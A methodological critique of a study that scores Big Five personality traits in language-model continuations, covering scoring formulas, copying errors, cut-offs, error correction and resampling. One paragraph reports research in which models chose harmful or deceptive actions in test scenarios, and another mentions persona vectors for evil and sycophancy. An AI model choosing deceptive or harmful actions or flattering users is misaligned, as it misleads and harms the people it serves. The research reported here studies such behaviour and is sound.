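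score = (*n* + 2*U* + 5*F*) / (*n* + *F*)

This formula and the values of *n* are both reconstructions, with *n* chosen to fit the published scores. The values are 62 for openness, 56 for conscientiousness, 60 for extraversion, 65 for agreeableness and 51 for neuroticism. With these values, the formula reproduces all 45 scores of the nine older models to within 0.01.

For ChatGPT's extraversion, PsyAttention flagged 58 continuations of sentences by extraverts and 60 of sentences by introverts. The score is therefore

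(60 + 2 × 58 + 5 × 60) / (60 + 60) = 476 / 120 = 3.97

which is the published figure.

The formula doesn't reproduce most of the scores for the five newer models (GLM4, Llama 3, their chat versions and GPT-4o), though a few fit, such as Llama 3 Chat's conscientiousness and extraversion. LLaMA and GLM4 have the same counts for openness, yet their scores are 1.92 and 2.01. GPT-4o and GLM4-Chat have the same counts for all five traits but different scores for all five. Two models are unlikely to match on ten counts by chance, so one row of counts is probably a copy of the other.

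Some of these discrepancies are large enough to change a model's profile. Llama 3's counts give scores of 2.08 for both agreeableness and neuroticism, but the published scores are 3.10 and 3.16. Zhang and colleagues say that a model has a trait when its score is above 3, so Llama 3 has both traits by the published scores and neither by the counts. The number of seed texts is also unclear, because the description of the method gives 50 per trait but the table of counts has 120 texts per model. The calculations below therefore use the nine older models unless otherwise stated.

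### Why the highest score is about 4

A person who gives the most extraverted answer to every item on a questionnaire scores 5. A model can't score 5 under this rule, because even if PsyAttention flags every continuation, those that follow an extravert's sentence are worth only 3. With *U* = *n* and *F* = 120 − *n*, the formula becomes

highest score = 5 − *n* / 60

The highest possible score is 4.00 for extraversion, and it ranges from 3.92 for agreeableness to 4.15 for neuroticism. ChatGPT's 3.97 for extraversion is therefore almost the maximum, although it looks only fairly high on a five-point scale.

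The scale differs from the questionnaire's in the middle as well. Suppose the researchers had scored the students' own essays by the same rule. To keep the algebra simple, suppose also that half the students have the trait and that PsyAttention is right about a share *a* of the essays in each half. Then *U* = *na* and *F* = *n*(1 − *a*), and the score is

(*n* + 2*na* + 5*n*(1 − *a*)) / (*n* + *n*(1 − *a*)) = (6 − 3*a*) / (2 − *a*) = 3

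The students would score 3 whatever PsyAttention's accuracy, because the accuracy cancels out. A writer as extraverted as the average student should therefore score about 3, not the 3.41 that people average on the questionnaire. Zhang and colleagues subtract the questionnaire averages from the models' text scores and use the differences to judge which model is most like a person. These differences have no clear meaning because the two scales have different maximums and midpoints.

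The researchers also report that GPT-4o comes closest to people in the spread of its scores, but this is mostly a result of how they calculated the spread. They give a standard deviation of 0.13 for ChatGPT's extraversion, against 1.03 for people. But 0.13 is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no variable that is yes in 118 cases out of 120. The 1s, 3s and 5s that make up ChatGPT's score have a standard deviation of 1.06. The figures for the other older models have the same fault, while those for the newer models are too large to be the spread of a yes-or-no variable.

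The scoring rule also distorts the scores by leaving out the fourth case, in which neither the student who wrote the sentence nor the text that continues it has the trait. For BLOOM's agreeableness, PsyAttention flagged 6 of the 120 texts, and 51 of the unflagged ones fell into the fourth case. The score of 1.29 comes from the remaining 69 texts, most of which count as 1. If texts in the fourth case counted as 3, like the other texts that match their student, BLOOM would score 2.02. The omission lowers scores most for models with few flagged texts. ChatGPT's extraversion score would be the same if the fourth case were included.

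### The student's trait makes almost no difference

The distinction between a 3 and a 5 makes sense only if a student's trait carries over into the continuation. If it does, opening sentences by extraverts should lead to extraverted text more often than those by introverts. PsyAttention flagged 58 of ChatGPT's 60 continuations as extraverted after sentences by extraverts, and all 60 after sentences by introverts. The next table shows the percentage flagged for the nine older models combined, using the reconstructed values of *n*.

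| Trait | Student had the trait | Student lacked the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 18 | 26 |
| Conscientiousness | 46 | 54 |
| Extraversion | 57 | 65 |
| Agreeableness | 38 | 40 |
| Neuroticism | 35 | 33 |

For four of the five traits, PsyAttention flagged slightly more continuations when the student lacked the trait. The models all continued the same seed texts, so a few unusual sentences could account for these small differences. But there is no sign of the effect the rule assumes.

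This is not surprising, because PsyAttention makes many errors even with a whole essay, and a single opening sentence gives far less evidence about its writer. The seed texts can still affect what a model writes. For example, "I miss the way my life used to be a little bit" makes a sad continuation more likely, but students of any personality might have written it.

If the student's trait doesn't matter, a model's score depends almost entirely on the share of its texts that PsyAttention flags. With equal numbers of students with and without the trait, and a flagged share *q*, the formula reduces to

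score = (1 + 7*q*) / (1 + *q*)

A model with a quarter of its texts flagged scores 2.2, and one with three-quarters flagged scores 3.6. The percentage of flagged texts would be easier to understand and contain nearly the same information.

### Comparison with the questionnaire

The researchers also gave the models a Big Five questionnaire with 120 statements. The models had to rate each one by choosing from five options, ranging from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". Chat models received the question alone, while base models first saw three sample answers. LLaMA has no questionnaire scores because it only repeated the prompt.

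To compare the two methods, Zhang and colleagues took the difference between the questionnaire score and the text score for each trait, squared the five differences, averaged them and took the square root. This root mean square error is 0 if the two methods agree exactly. It was lowest for Llama 3 Chat, at 0.32, and highest for Flan-T5, at 2.05. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two methods are relatively consistent and that researchers can use them together.

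However, the error can be low even when the two methods disagree, because most of the questionnaire scores are between 3 and 4. A model with 60 per cent of its texts flagged for every trait would have text scores of about 3.25, and would appear to agree well with almost any of these questionnaire scores. A better test is whether the models that score high on one method also score high on the other, and they do not. BLOOMZ, an instruction-trained version of BLOOM, has the highest questionnaire scores for conscientiousness and extraversion, but only BLOOM and Flan-T5 have lower text scores for these traits. Across the 12 models with both kinds of score, the correlation for extraversion is about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

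Several rows in the comparison also appear to be copying errors:

- ChatGPT's text scores for conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism are those of another model, Self-alpaca. With its own scores, ChatGPT would have all four traits instead of only the first two, and its error would be 0.62 instead of 0.71.
- GPT-4o's questionnaire scores for the same four traits are identical to the human averages. The researchers describe GPT-4o as the chat model closest to people on the questionnaire.
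- ChatGPT's questionnaire scores match ChatGLM's except for a difference of 0.01 in conscientiousness. They differ from the human averages by 0.34 on average, although the paper's abstract gives 0.22 for ChatGPT.

The finding that ChatGPT is conscientious and extraverted but neither agreeable nor neurotic therefore rests on another model's scores.

### Do the traits come from pretraining data?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a chat model's personality comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, which produces a base model, and that later training on instructions only brings out traits that were already there. They base this on comparisons in which chat models scored higher than base models and kept every trait that their own base model had.

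A third argument uses the share of flagged texts that began with a sentence by a student with the trait, or *U* / (*U* + *F*). This share differed by an average of only 0.04, both between LLaMA and Alpaca and between GPT-Neo and ChatGPT. The researchers consider this strong evidence that chat models have the same personality as their base models. But if flagging doesn't depend on the student's trait, the share will be close to *n* / 120 for every model. For extraversion that is 0.50, and ChatGPT's share is 0.49. The share therefore describes the set of seed texts, and any two models should have similar values. GPT-Neo and ChatGPT do, although they are not a base model and its chat version. A different organisation made GPT-Neo, and ChatGPT's base is GPT-3, according to the paper.

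The researchers also compare LLaMA with Llama 3, which had more training data. PsyAttention flagged the same number of texts by the two models for openness, and fewer by Llama 3 for the other four traits, including conscientiousness (39, against 60 for LLaMA). Contrary to these counts, the researchers report that Llama 3 scores at least as high as LLaMA on every trait, and they infer that more data helps a model to express personality.

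The most informative test used Self-alpaca, a model that the researchers made by training LLaMA on the instructions Stanford had used for Alpaca. They first removed by hand everything related to emotions, moods and self-awareness, which left 31,000 instructions. If instruction training only brings out traits the model already has, removing this material should not matter much. The table shows the number of flagged texts out of 120.

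| Trait | LLaMA | Self-alpaca | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 22 | 31 | 34 |
| Conscientiousness | 60 | 66 | 117 |
| Extraversion | 76 | 83 | 114 |
| Agreeableness | 33 | 45 | 102 |
| Neuroticism | 27 | 41 | 91 |
| All five | 218 | 266 | 458 |

Training on the full set of instructions added 240 flags, compared with 48 when the emotional and self-related material was filtered out. Zhang and colleagues interpret Self-alpaca's small increase as a sign that instructions reveal hidden traits. The simpler reading is that most of Alpaca's additional flags came from the content of its instructions. However, the filtered set was also smaller, and each kind of training was run only once, so some of the gap could have other causes. Removing the same number of instructions at random would have been a fairer control.

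Alpaca had more flags than LLaMA for both agreeableness and neuroticism, although these traits tend to go in opposite directions in people. This suggests a general change in the kind of text the model writes. Alpaca's continuations averaged 100 words, compared with 540 for LLaMA's. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that instruction training alters a model's linguistic profile, and a classifier trained on students' essays could easily react to such a change. A model with more flags for every trait will also keep all the traits of its base model, so finding that no traits were lost adds little evidence.

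Questionnaires give different results for instruction training. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six base models with their instruction-trained versions, using three prompts, three temperatures and three repetitions. The instruction-trained models were more open and agreeable and less neurotic, while extraversion and conscientiousness did not change significantly. If training only extended existing traits, neuroticism would not have fallen. Base models answer questionnaires poorly, which weakens the comparison, but questionnaires and sentence continuation give opposite results for how instruction training affects neuroticism.

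### Experiments on training data

A direct test of the claim would change only the pretraining data. Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, came close by continuing the pretraining of Llama 3 8B on 11 mixtures of text, such as legal cases, classic literature or programming forums. They took about 69 million tokens from every source, then gave each version of the model a 1,000-item Big Five questionnaire. They conclude that different texts produce distinct and stable personalities.

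The differences were small, with no trait score moving more than 0.42 from the original model's. All the scores, before and after the additional training, were between 2.75 and 3.46, and the answers had standard deviations of 1.07 to 1.58. Choosing among the five options at random would give an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so many of these models may hardly have responded to what the statements said. Extraversion fell in all 11 versions, which looks more like an effect of the additional training itself than of any particular kind of text.

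Wang and colleagues also measured features of the training texts and matched them with the trait scores. They had expected texts with many commands to make a model more extraverted. The model trained on the mixture with the most commands, which included mathematical material, scored 2.99 for extraversion, below the original model's 3.33. They explain the exception by the frequent use of "we" in mathematical writing. With 11 models and five features, such an explanation is easy to find after the fact.

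In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI systems. For one version, about 1 per cent of the training data was artificial documents in which AI systems behaved well in high-stakes situations. The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them harmful or deceptive. The model trained on ordinary data chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time, and the model trained with the additional documents chose it 9 per cent of the time. After identical instruction training, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the models chose it 34 and 9 per cent of the time, respectively.

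Pretraining data can therefore change how a model behaves, and the change can survive later training. But when Tice and colleagues gave the base models multiple-choice questions about the Big Five, they found "minimal differences" between the models. The documents strongly affected how the models behaved in the situations described but had little effect on general personality. This doesn't rule out that other texts, such as millions of personal blogs, could shift a model's Big Five traits.

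A separate line of research examines models' internal activity. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied four qualities: evil, sycophancy (agreeing with the user whatever the facts), impoliteness and humor. For each quality, they had a model write texts with and without it, averaged the model's internal activity for each set, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a set of numbers called a persona vector. Adding this vector to the model's activity while it writes makes the text show more of the quality.

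In OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, and these early vectors still worked on the finished chat model. The quality of evil was almost fully developed early on, but humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Later training changed how strongly the vectors worked, and the biggest reduction came when the model was trained on pairs of better and worse answers.

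These results support part of what Zhang and colleagues claim. During pretraining, a model learns to write like an evil or rude character, and later training doesn't erase that ability. But a model that can write in an anxious voice need not do so by default, just as a novelist can write an anxious character without being anxious. A trait score is meant to measure what the model does by default, which can change a great deal after pretraining.

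Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) draw this distinction explicitly in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a base model learns to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It took an internal direction associated with the assistant character in two chat models and applied it to the corresponding base models, which then more often completed sentences such as "I would describe myself as" with words like "friendly" and "kind". The assistant seems to draw mainly on helpful human characters from the pretraining data.

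If this account is right, a base model has no single personality, and a different seed text could produce a different one. Chat models would vary less, because later training has favoured one character. None of the experiments on training data tested this with free text. Wang and colleagues and Tice and colleagues both used fixed answer options, so it is still unknown whether different pretraining data would change the trait scores of a model's own writing.

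## How the cut-off decides which traits a model has

Zhang and colleagues report that Llama 3 is conscientious, extraverted, agreeable and neurotic. This result depends on two cut-offs. PsyAttention flags a single text if it scores above the text cut-off, and the researchers say that a model has a trait if its average score is above the model cut-off of 3. Moving either cut-off can change which traits a model is said to have, even if its texts stay the same.

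### What the text cut-off does

A classifier can miss texts that show a trait and flag texts that don't. Its sensitivity, *s*, is the share of texts with the trait that it flags. Its specificity, *c*, is the share of texts without the trait that it doesn't flag. With a lower text cut-off, the classifier flags more texts of both kinds, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls.

If half the essays in a test set have the trait, accuracy is the average of *s* and *c*, so classifiers with different balances between the two can have the same accuracy. A classifier that recognises 64 per cent of extraverts and 64 per cent of introverts has an accuracy of 64 per cent. So does one that recognises 90 per cent of extraverts and 38 per cent of introverts, but it would flag about three-quarters of the essays as written by extraverts.

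Such imbalances are common. In *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and four small open models decide whether each Big Five trait was present in student essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts. They calculated an F1 score for each answer, "present" and "absent", which is high only if the model gives that answer to most of the texts that deserve it and to few others. Both scores reached 0.5 in only 13 of 135 experiments. Adding a description of the trait to the prompt had the same effect on the open models as lowering the text cut-off. With it, they almost always recognised more of the texts in which the trait was present and fewer of those in which it was absent.

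The human labels in these tests also come from a cut-off. The Essays dataset labels 51 per cent of its students conscientious. The Reddit collection came with trait scores from 1 to 100, and Di Cursi and colleagues set a stricter cut-off so that only strong cases would count, which labels 18 per cent of the Reddit texts as the work of conscientious writers. The gap between 51 and 18 per cent may therefore be weak evidence of how students and Reddit users differ.

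### Correcting the flagged share

If the sensitivity and specificity are known, simple algebra can correct for the classifier's errors. Let π be the true share of texts that show the trait. The classifier rightly flags a share *s* of these, and wrongly flags a share 1 − *c* of the rest. The flagged share *p* is therefore

*p* = *s*π + (1 − *c*)(1 − π)

and solving for π gives

π = (*p* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

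Epidemiologists have long used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for language models that grade other models' answers.

PsyAttention's accuracy for extraversion is 64 per cent. Zhang and colleagues don't give its sensitivity and specificity separately, so suppose for now that both are 0.64. If 30 per cent of a model's texts are extraverted, PsyAttention should flag 0.64 × 0.3 + 0.36 × 0.7, or about 44 per cent of them. It should flag 36 per cent if none are extraverted and 64 per cent if all are, so the flagged share has to lie between these two figures, apart from chance variation.

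ChatGPT's flagged share for extraversion is 118 out of 120, or 98 per cent. The correction gives

π = (0.98 + 0.64 − 1) / (0.64 + 0.64 − 1) ≈ 2.2

which would mean that 220 per cent of ChatGPT's texts are extraverted. These error rates therefore can't hold for ChatGPT's texts.

Unequal sensitivity (*s*) and specificity (*c*) could explain ChatGPT's result, but not the other models'. An accuracy of 64 per cent on a balanced test means that *s* and *c* add up to 1.28. The flagged share can't exceed the sensitivity, so flagging 98 per cent of ChatGPT's texts requires a sensitivity of at least 0.98, which leaves a specificity of about 0.30 or less. PsyAttention would then flag at least 70 per cent of introverts' essays as extraverted, and about 84 per cent of all student essays. Even if all of Flan-T5's 120 texts were introverted, a classifier with these rates would flag at least 70 per cent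 of them, but PsyAttention flagged only 8, or 7 per cent.

A single pair of error rates could produce both results only if the sensitivity were at least 0.98 and the specificity at least 0.93. That implies an accuracy of about 96 per cent, far above what PsyAttention achieved on the essays. The most likely explanation is that PsyAttention's error rates differ from model to model, which wouldn't be surprising, since Flan-T5's continuations are far shorter than ChatGPT's.

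Even with the right error rates, the corrected figure would be very uncertain. The denominator, *s* + *c* − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect classifier, 0 for one that does no better than chance, and about 0.28 for PsyAttention. Dividing by 0.28 makes any error in the flagged share 3.6 times as large. If PsyAttention flags 60 of 120 texts, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points for the flagged share and about 32 for the corrected share, so the true share could be anywhere from 18 to 82 per cent.

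In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied what happens when researchers measure a classifier's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for another's. When Mistral Large judged whether two other language models had answered biology questions correctly, its *J* was 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's. In a simulation where *J* was 0.3 for one model, close to PsyAttention's value, and 0.6 for the other, correcting the comparison between the models made it less accurate. Correcting PsyAttention's counts with error rates from student essays could therefore make them less accurate too.

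Scores corrected for judging errors can have wide intervals. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models for authoritarian attitudes by having them write open answers to statements from psychological questionnaires. An answer counted as authoritarian only if three judging models all agreed that it was. After correction, the share of authoritarian answers was 17 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2 (95 per cent interval 7 to 36) and 52 per cent for EuroLLM (33 to 100). The intervals account for uncertainty in the judges' error rates, which were estimated from a limited number of hand-labelled answers.

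A correction for personality also needs true labels for the machine texts, for example from a panel of readers. Zhang and colleagues collected none.

### What a score above 3 means

The model cut-off of 3 is the middle answer on the questionnaire. Zhang and colleagues call it the usual threshold in human personality testing. But the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), the public collection their questionnaire comes from, gives no such threshold. Its guidance recommends comparing a person with a sample of similar people and treating scores within half a standard deviation of the sample's average as "average". It also warns against sorting people into types such as introvert and extravert. If human scores follow a bell curve with the averages and standard deviations that Zhang and colleagues report, a cut-off of 3 would class about three-quarters of people as agreeable.

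On the text scale, 3 has a different meaning, which follows from the formula rebuilt from the paper's counts. There *n* counts the seed texts by students with the trait, and *U* and *F* count the flagged continuations of these and of the other seed texts. A score is above 3 when

(*n* + 2*U* + 5*F*) / (*n* + *F*) > 3

Multiplying both sides by *n* + *F* gives

*n* + 2*U* + 5*F* > 3*n* + 3*F*

and collecting terms gives

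*U* + *F* > *n*

The left side is the total number of flagged texts. By this rule, therefore, a model has a trait exactly when PsyAttention flags more of its texts than there are seed texts by students with the trait. It doesn't matter which seed texts the flagged continuations came from, so the distinction between a 3 and a 5 affects the size of a score but never whether the model counts as having the trait. Counting the omitted fourth case as 3 wouldn't change that either, because adding 3s to an average can't move it from one side of 3 to the other.

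To be classed as having a trait, a model needs more than a set number of flagged texts, ranging from 51 for neuroticism to 65 for agreeableness. PsyAttention flagged 58 of GPT-Neo's texts as agreeable, so the model scored 2.85 and was classed as "not agreeable". If 58 of its texts had been flagged as neurotic, it would have been classed as neurotic. Half the students in the full Essays dataset are labelled neurotic, so the low cut-off for neuroticism seems to come from the particular opening sentences that the researchers drew.

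Some verdicts depended on very few texts. ChatGLM had 63 texts flagged for agreeableness and 49 for neuroticism, and three more for either trait would have raised its score for that trait above 3. Its flagged share for agreeableness was 52.5 per cent, with a margin of error of about 9 points, so it is unclear whether ChatGLM belongs above or below the 54 per cent cut-off.

The rule compares how often PsyAttention flags a model's texts with *n*, the number of students who have the trait according to their questionnaires. If PsyAttention flags 84 per cent of student essays as extraverted, as one of the calculations above would require, a model that writes just like the students would easily pass as extraverted. A fairer comparison would use the share of student texts that PsyAttention flags, preferably texts of the same length as the model's.

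### The same scores under other cut-offs

The next table lists the traits of eight models, based on the published text scores, under three cut-offs: 3.0, 3.2, and the human questionnaire average for each trait.

| Model | Above 3.0 | Above 3.2 | Above human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | C, E | E | none |
| GPT-Neo | C, E | E | E |
| Llama 3 | C, E, A, N | C, E | N |
| Alpaca | C, E, A, N | C, E, A, N | C, E, A, N |
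| ChatGLM | C, E | C, E | C, E, N |
| ChatGPT | C, E, A, N | C, E, A, N | C, E, N |
| Llama 3 Chat | C, E, A, N | C, E, A, N | E, N |
| GPT-4o | C, E, N | C, E | E, N |

Llama 3 has four traits with a cut-off of 3.0 and two with a cut-off of 3.2. When the cut-off is the human average for each trait, it has only neuroticism, one of the two traits it lost at 3.2. GPT-4o also loses neuroticism at 3.2 and regains it with the human averages, but then it loses conscientiousness. The human average is 3.60 for conscientiousness and only 2.80 for neuroticism, so using the averages makes the cut-off higher than both fixed values for some traits and lower for others.

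Ten of the 14 models change profile under at least one of these cut-offs. Of the other four, BLOOM, BLOOMZ and Flan-T5 have no traits under any cut-off, and Alpaca always has the same four traits.

Neither 3.0 nor 3.2 has any special justification as a cut-off. When half the seed texts come from students with the trait, the difference between the two is about ten flagged texts out of 120, which is roughly the margin of error for a single set of texts. The human averages have a different weakness, since they come from a questionnaire with another scale. For Llama 3 and GPT-4o, the published scores also don't match the counts. Based on its counts, and with the same seed texts as the older models, Llama 3 would have only extraversion, which is a fourth profile for the same model.

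Whether a score passes a fixed cut-off also depends on how high the scoring tool tends to score. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026), seven language models rated the same 1,946 transcripts of company earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and uncertainty. On average, about a third of the variation in scores came from differences between transcripts on which the models agreed, and another third came from some models consistently giving higher scores than others. Averaging over all seven models made the ranking of transcripts reliable, by a common standard, for 10 of the 13 measures, but it made the level of the scores, which a cut-off relies on, reliable for only 5. Earnings calls are very different from diaries, but the same weakness could affect any trait score that a language model assigns.

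### Continuous scores and a human baseline

Sotto Porat and Rabinovich (2025), in *Who are you, ChatGPT?*, compared models with people without using a model cut-off. They collected open-ended questions and people's replies from 175 Reddit communities, on subjects from homeschooling to microbial life on other planets. The human baseline was 11,678 replies of 100 to 300 words.

The researchers then gave a selection of the same posts to six models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. The prompt began "Behave like several social media users" and asked for as many comments on each post as the researchers had collected from people, written as if by different users. The researchers aimed for about 10,000 comments per model and ran each model at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. Mixtral often wrote too little, so they accepted comments of 50 words or more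 from it.

A classifier from *On the Interplay between Musical Preferences and Personality* (Shem-Tov and Rabinovich, 2025) scored every comment. It converts a text into a list of numbers that represent its meaning, then calculates a probability between 0 and 1 that the text shows a high level of a given trait. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich averaged these probabilities instead of turning them into yes-or-no flags. The table shows the averages at temperature 0.

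| Writer | O | E | A | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.425 | 0.491 | 0.309 | 0.512 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.440 | 0.490 | 0.330 | 0.518 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.444 | 0.485 | 0.354 | 0.493 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.453 | 0.481 | 0.376 | 0.483 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.474 | 0.493 | 0.395 | 0.442 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.472 | 0.486 | 0.400 | 0.476 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.476 | 0.491 | 0.416 | 0.450 |

The researchers also report conscientiousness scores but decline to interpret them, because they think the trait rarely shows in word choice. Temperature made almost no difference. Most of the differences between models and people are statistically significant, but with thousands of comments, even tiny differences would be significant.

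With a cut-off of 0.5, neither people nor any of the models would count as agreeable. This would hide the clearest result, which is that Llama 3.3's average agreeableness score is 0.107 above the human average. That gap is 1.6 times the standard deviation among human comments, while Claude's is 0.021, or about a third of a standard deviation. For neuroticism, the same cut-off would exaggerate a small difference, because people, at 0.512, would count as neurotic and GPT-4.1, at 0.493, would not.

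The agreeableness figures also show how much the text cut-off matters. The next table gives the estimated percentage of comments the classifier would flag at three text cut-offs, assuming each writer's scores follow a bell curve with the published average and standard deviation.

| Text cut-off | People | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 55 | 67 | 91 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 16 | 57 |
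| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 17 |

Suppose a writer counts as agreeable when the classifier flags more than half of that writer's comments. With a text cut-off of 0.3, people and both models count as agreeable. With 0.4, only Llama 3.3 does, and with 0.5, none of the three do. The three rank in the same order at all three cut-offs.

The 0.5 cut-off is arbitrary for this classifier. Shem-Tov and Rabinovich trained it on a few hundred deliberately exaggerated passages per trait, written by GPT-3.5. A highly extraverted passage begins "I absolutely thrive in social settings", and a disagreeable one includes a complaint about having to "babysit grown adults". A text scores 0.5 when the classifier places it midway between the two exaggerated extremes, and most ordinary comments resemble neither. The same researchers criticise the Essays dataset for splitting students at the median, because they consider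 most of its texts fairly neutral.

The classifier identified 87 to 99 per cent of exaggerated passages written by Gemini, another language model, depending on the trait. Readers agreed with its labels for 86 per cent of 250 real Reddit texts. The Reddit users had not filled in questionnaires, so these checks concern how a text comes across. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich describe the training data as Reddit discussions, but Shem-Tov and Rabinovich used Reddit only for the texts they later analysed.

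As further evidence for the classifier, Sotto Porat and Rabinovich point out that human comments scored highest for neuroticism in communities about obsessive-compulsive disorder, post-traumatic stress and bipolar disorder, among others. This is expected, but it also shows how closely the scores follow the topic. A model that wrote about holidays would look calmer than people who wrote about trauma. The study removes much of this problem by having models and people reply to the same posts, which is its main strength.

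All six models are more agreeable than people, as the researchers conclude. They also conclude that all the models are less neurotic, but Claude's average neuroticism of 0.518 is slightly above the human 0.512 at both temperatures. The difference is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which suggests that Claude's comments are about as neurotic as people's.

Comparing scores with the baseline cancels errors that affect all texts equally, such as scoring agreeableness too low, but not errors that arise because the classifier reacts differently to machine text. Such errors could easily occur here, because GPT-3.5 wrote the agreeable training passages in the warm, earnest tone typical of chat models, and the classifier may have learned to recognise that tone. The models were also prompted to imitate social media users, and their comments included personal details, such as a car accident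 in one by Llama 3.3. The researchers acknowledge that this instruction may have shaped the style, and that the scores may reflect superficial writing habits.

### When a verdict is worth having

Cut-offs are useful because they give plain answers. "Llama 3.3 is agreeable" is easier to understand than an average probability of 0.416, and someone choosing a model for a helpline must eventually say yes or no. A cut-off can help with that decision if it marks a level that matters to it, such as the point at which users start to find replies cold. Researchers would have to find that point by studying users, and set the cut-off there before looking at the models' scores.

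None of the cut-offs for personality discussed here has such a basis. The 3 is the middle of a questionnaire scale, and the 0.5 is the middle of a probability scale. Continuous scores show whether a model is far above the cut-off or three texts short of it, and an interval shows when the data are not enough to tell which side of the cut-off it is on. If a score is near the cut-off, the verdict can also change from one run to the next.

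For most research purposes, it would be more useful to report the difference between a model's average score and that of people who wrote on the same task, with an uncertainty interval and the spread of both sets of scores. Readers who need to decide whether a model has a trait can then apply their own cut-off. The interval should account for the relation between comments on the same post, which share a topic. It should also allow for classifier errors, which Sotto Porat and Rabinovich did not measure separately for human and machine text. They could do so by asking people to rate a sample of both without knowing which was which.

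## What repeated sampling can and cannot show

Zhang and colleagues repeated their sentence-continuation test ten times and got similar scores each time. They took this as proof that the method "can avoid the influence of hallucinations". Resampling means repeating a measurement with newly drawn material to see how much the score changes. It helps separate lasting differences between models from luck, but it only exposes errors in the parts of the measurement that change between runs.

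### What can be redrawn

A trait score from free text depends on at least six things that a researcher could draw again or replace.

| What changes | Source of error it exposes |
|---|---|
| The generation (same prompt, new text) | Randomness in the sampling of words |
| The seed texts | A few unusual opening sentences |
| The prompt wording | Sensitivity to phrasing |
| The dataset behind the seed texts | Dependence on one group of writers and their topics |
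| The scoring tool | The tool's own errors and tendencies |
| The model version | Changes made by the developer |

*Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) gave questionnaires twice to 500 simulated respondents, each produced by a language model from a fixed numerical profile. Only the random draw of each answer differed between the two rounds, so their correlation measures sampling noise alone. The paper warns against equating this correlation with the retest reliability of people, who answer the second time on another day and perhaps in another mood.

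Generating text from new seed texts tests more than generating again from the same ones, because the model also has to write about other topics. If the seed texts all come from one collection of student essays, however, the score may still depend on what students write about. When two tools score the same texts, any difference between the scores must come from the tools.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on ratings by language models, advises researchers to record version numbers and access dates because companies update proprietary models without notice. This applies to the model that does the scoring as well as the one under test, which is why *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automated essay scoring, compares versions of the same judge.

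### The standard error and the bootstrap

Suppose a model writes *n* texts independently of one another, and their scores have a standard deviation of *s*. The average score then has a standard error of

*s* / √*n*

which is roughly how far the average would move if the model wrote another *n* texts. With a standard deviation of 1 and 100 texts, the standard error is 0.1. Halving it to 0.05 takes 400 texts.

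*Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) illustrates the rule with a task unrelated to personality. A language model rated one picture of a lecture board 5,000 times, and the researchers averaged random subsets of these ratings. The spread of the averages shrank in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of ratings in each subset, and going beyond about 50 ratings reduced it only slightly. A stable average alone couldn't show whether the board was readable.

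The bootstrap estimates the same kind of uncertainty without a formula. From 120 scored texts, a computer draws 120 at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some texts appear twice and others not at all. It calculates the score for this new set and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results is the uncertainty interval. This method is useful for scores more complicated than an average.

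When seed texts are continued more than once, a bootstrap has to draw whole seed texts with all their continuations. Continuations of the same seed text tend to resemble one another, so ten continuations of each of 12 seed texts contain less information than one continuation of each of 120. Suppose a classifier flags half of all texts, which gives a yes-or-no flag a variance of 0.25, and that 0.05 of this comes from the seed texts and 0.20 from the generation. With 120 seed texts continued once each, the standard error of the flagged share is √(0.25/120), or 4.6 percentage points. With 12 seed texts continued ten times each, it is √(0.05/12 + 0.20/120), or 7.6 points. A bootstrap that draws single texts would understate the standard error in the second case.

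Bootstrap resampling does not change any text's score. If the classifier wrongly scores politeness as agreeableness, all 1,000 bootstrap results contain that error.

### Ten runs with similar scores

Zhang and colleagues ran the whole procedure ten times, drawing new seed texts from the Essays dataset each time. For 13 models and five traits, they report the average of the ten scores, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) and the number of runs with a score above the model cut-off of 3. The variances range from 0.01 to 0.06. In 49 of the 65 combinations of model and trait, all ten scores fell on the same side of 3, and in the other 16, eight or nine did.

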